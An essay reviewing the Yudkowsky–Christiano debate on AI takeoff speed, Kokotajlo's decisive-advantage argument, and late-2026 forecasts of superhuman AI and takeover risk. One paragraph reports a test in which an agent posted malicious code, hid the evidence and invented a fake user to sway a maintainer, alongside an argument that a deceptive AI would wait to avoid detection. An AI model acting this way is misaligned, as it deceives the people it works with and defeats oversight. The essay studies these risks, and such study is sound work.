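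Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most sharply about economic output. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the decisive system appeared, because laws and bureaucracy block most improvements. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build new things such as factories, solar panels, robots and chips. He concluded that Yudkowsky's view allowed an AI to suddenly end the world but not to suddenly earn a lot of money.

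### Chimpanzees and humans

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses human evolution as its main test case. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the two species still have similar brains in many respects. Yet only humans have built anything like cities or nuclear reactors. The paper treats this rapid gain in human abilities as some support for the idea that AI will also, at some point, start to improve very quickly.

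Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that progress by that measure may have been gradual. The human ability to do science or run an economy was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly. In his view, chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing had selected them to be useful. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness directly, so he expected it to rise more steadily.

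He added that the human case could provide only limited support for a sudden takeoff. Suppose someone who expects smooth progress in AI would have given Christiano's explanation a 25% chance before looking at human evolution. The leap then had at least roughly a 25% chance of happening on the smooth view and at most a 100% chance on the sudden view, so observing it can multiply the odds of the sudden view by no more than about four. A person who began with 10% confidence in that view should end with no more than about 31%.

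Yudkowsky replied that explanations designed to excuse a few awkward facts often deserve a low initial probability. If that probability were 2% instead of 25%, the odds could rise fiftyfold, and the same person could end up at about 85%. The formula is undisputed, but nobody has a good way to choose the number to put into it.

His main counter-argument was that evolution's goal doesn't matter. Selection for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals changed relatively few genes, yet it produced brains that could also design nuclear plants. That shows a small change to a mind can make it far more general. Developers could come across a similar change whatever they were aiming for. He granted that current training methods follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, but saw no reason to assume they would stay on it.

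*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also questions Christiano's answer, asking whether developers will really pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One reader replied that the quality of the search matters less than its target. Culture gave little immediate advantage in reproduction, so evolution did not strongly favour it at first. But culture is very useful, so even clumsy developers who kept testing for usefulness would pick up its early forms. This is a good defence of Christiano if the early forms are useful enough to notice. If an ability helps only once it is nearly complete, developers could miss it as evolution did.

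Another explanation of the human leap is that people found a new way to pass on knowledge. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what an animal learns is usually lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. People pass on much of what they learn. If this caused the leap, AI may already have made much of the equivalent gain, because language models learn from a vast store of human writing. A further leap would then need another new way to pass on knowledge, and one plausible candidate is AI systems that learn on the job and copy what they learn to one another.

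Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence that AI will achieve comparable effects in one step, because it is a single example and archaeologists still disagree about how abruptly modern human behaviour appeared.

### How a gradual takeoff could give one group a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could come to dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff. People who expect such a takeoff often infer that no project could, because its rivals would never be far behind. Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough of a lead, in technology and other respects, to take over the world.

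A lead of any given length contains more progress when everything moves faster. Kokotajlo thought that a project might get 3 years ahead if progress were 10 times faster than usual, or 0.3 years ahead if it were 100 times faster. Either lead would equal about thirty years of ordinary progress, which he thought had historically been enough for one country to dominate others. The leader could also keep its discoveries secret so that rivals could not build on them.

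One critic tested the idea by imagining Germany in 1939 moved back to 1910. Its weapons would be thirty years ahead of everyone else's, but it would lose the trading partners that supplied its industry, and its war effort might collapse. A thirty-year lead is therefore a smaller advantage than it seems if the leader depends on suppliers who have not advanced. An AI company that relied on other firms for chips and electricity would have the same problem.

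Another weakness of Kokotajlo's argument is that it works only if leaks speed up less than research does. If research becomes ten times as fast but rivals also copy discoveries ten times as quickly, the leader is no further ahead in technology than before. A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo decided that a key part of it was "importantly flawed". He offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

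No model since GPT-4 has led the Epoch index for much more than three months, which is slightly less than Kokotajlo's minimum lead for even the fastest pace he considered. But public rankings may understate the real gap, because companies also have unreleased models. Kokotajlo's central point, that smooth progress does not guarantee a balance of power, still holds.

### What each side expected, and what has happened since

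Yudkowsky and Christiano tried in 2021 to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the period after AI became extremely powerful, so he had little chance of winning a bet before then. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises, such as AlphaGo, without predicting new ones. Yudkowsky thought progress from 2015 to 2020 had been even more sudden than he had expected, and counted this as his own error.

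Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano suggested that its annual revenue might quickly reach somewhat under $10 million and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he should not be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

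Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million a year by 2026. By April 2026 a single rival product, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Christiano was right that programming tools would improve through many commercial versions, but the growth in his illustration was much too slow. Yudkowsky's range included the outcome, but it was wide enough to include nearly any outcome.

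So far, AI research has gone more as Christiano predicted than as Yudkowsky did. Christiano predicted that AI would automate this research gradually, while Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, largely because of AI, which is the kind of intermediate stage Christiano expected. Progress in 2025 was also fairly steady. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found that progress on METR's time horizon was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up their training.

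AI systems have also given more visible warnings than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. In 2021 he reasoned that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would bide its time to avoid being caught. In November 2026 Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent did not wait. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code to complete a task, hid the evidence, and created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable. Christiano's view predicts imperfect early attempts at deception like this one. But the test is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do, because a system that hid its actions successfully would not appear in such reports.

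Other evidence favours Yudkowsky. In 2021 Christiano expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to fall behind other companies that stood to gain from AI, because competitors would push down its high prices. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet the year before. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, so one firm kept a large advantage for years in a market where rivals had strong incentives to catch up. The AI proofs of famous conjectures in autumn 2026 also show that steady improvement can produce sudden results.

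Economic growth so far is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. AI has so far added well under 1% to American output, but Christiano expected growth to accelerate only once AI was much more capable, and Yudkowsky expected it to stay ordinary until the end.

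### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's previous forecast for superhuman AI researchers was the earliest in the group, and it gave a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029.

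Their biggest reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic. It implies that progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group then used several methods to estimate when superhuman AI researchers would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
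| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

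Several of the methods rely on recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The last method also selects the fastest runs of a model in which the 1.7-fold figure had less than a 4% chance. The predicted date depends heavily on whether that figure is right. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. When the group also required its model to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

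Christiano gave his own warning the same week, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped governments would intervene to reduce it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who organises the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

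A few days later, Christiano gave shorter-term figures in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He argued that AI could soon speed up its own development so much that people would lose control partway through. He thought laboratories would find it hard to pause because their security is too weak to stop rivals from stealing their systems or methods. He also doubted that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong.

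These figures don't contradict his earlier belief in continuity. His 2021 illustration went from a doubled pace to its limit in a year, and METR's estimate suggests that one leading company is now near the start of such a path. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* had already noted that Christiano's continuous takeoff was much faster than any mainstream view. The new forecast fits less well with his definition of "slow". To double in four years, world output would have to grow by about 19% a year, and it is growing far more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made output double within a year, the takeoff would not count as slow by his definition, even if AI itself had improved smoothly.

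Many economists now also consider rapid change possible. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the signatories warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that the resulting change could be larger than the industrial revolution and take far less time. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

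In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect human and organisational change to set the pace, would dispute this. The statement itself contains no such forecast. It describes what AI "may" and "could" do, so an economist who thought rapid transformation had a 10% chance could sign it as readily as one who thought it almost certain.

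### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The AI Futures Project publishes its mistakes, so its record is unusually easy to check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's estimate was far from their model's prediction. The group has therefore both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress within two years. These errors don't show whether the latest forecast is too early or too late, but they are a good reason to treat any single forecast year as the middle of a wide range.

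Forecasters can reasonably revise their views quickly when important evidence arrives, but much of this change rests on a single study of one company, which outsiders cannot fully check.

Forecasters also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that Christiano's interview gave him further reason to expect transformative AI soon. Tom Cunningham, who helped to organise the economists' statement, works at METR. Some of the experts also have ties to the companies they are judging. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when the statement appeared, and Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Such positions can give people better information but can also affect their judgement.

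The economists are better placed to judge how economies respond to new technology than how quickly AI will improve. Their endorsement of the statement also doesn't amount to an agreed forecast. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains. These answers need not conflict with the statement, since AI could transform the economy and still leave the total number of jobs about the same.

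The forecasts are harder to compare because they use different terms. Superhuman AI researchers, superintelligence, a takeover and a radically more powerful AI are separate developments, and years could pass between them. Forecasters can also give different probabilities under different definitions, even when their picture of the future stays the same. In a discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, Christiano put the chance of a soft takeoff at 70% and Kokotajlo put it at 30%. One participant thought a fast takeoff more likely, at about 85%, if doublings of world output were the test. The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although Christiano and the AI Futures Project are asking companies and governments to slow it.
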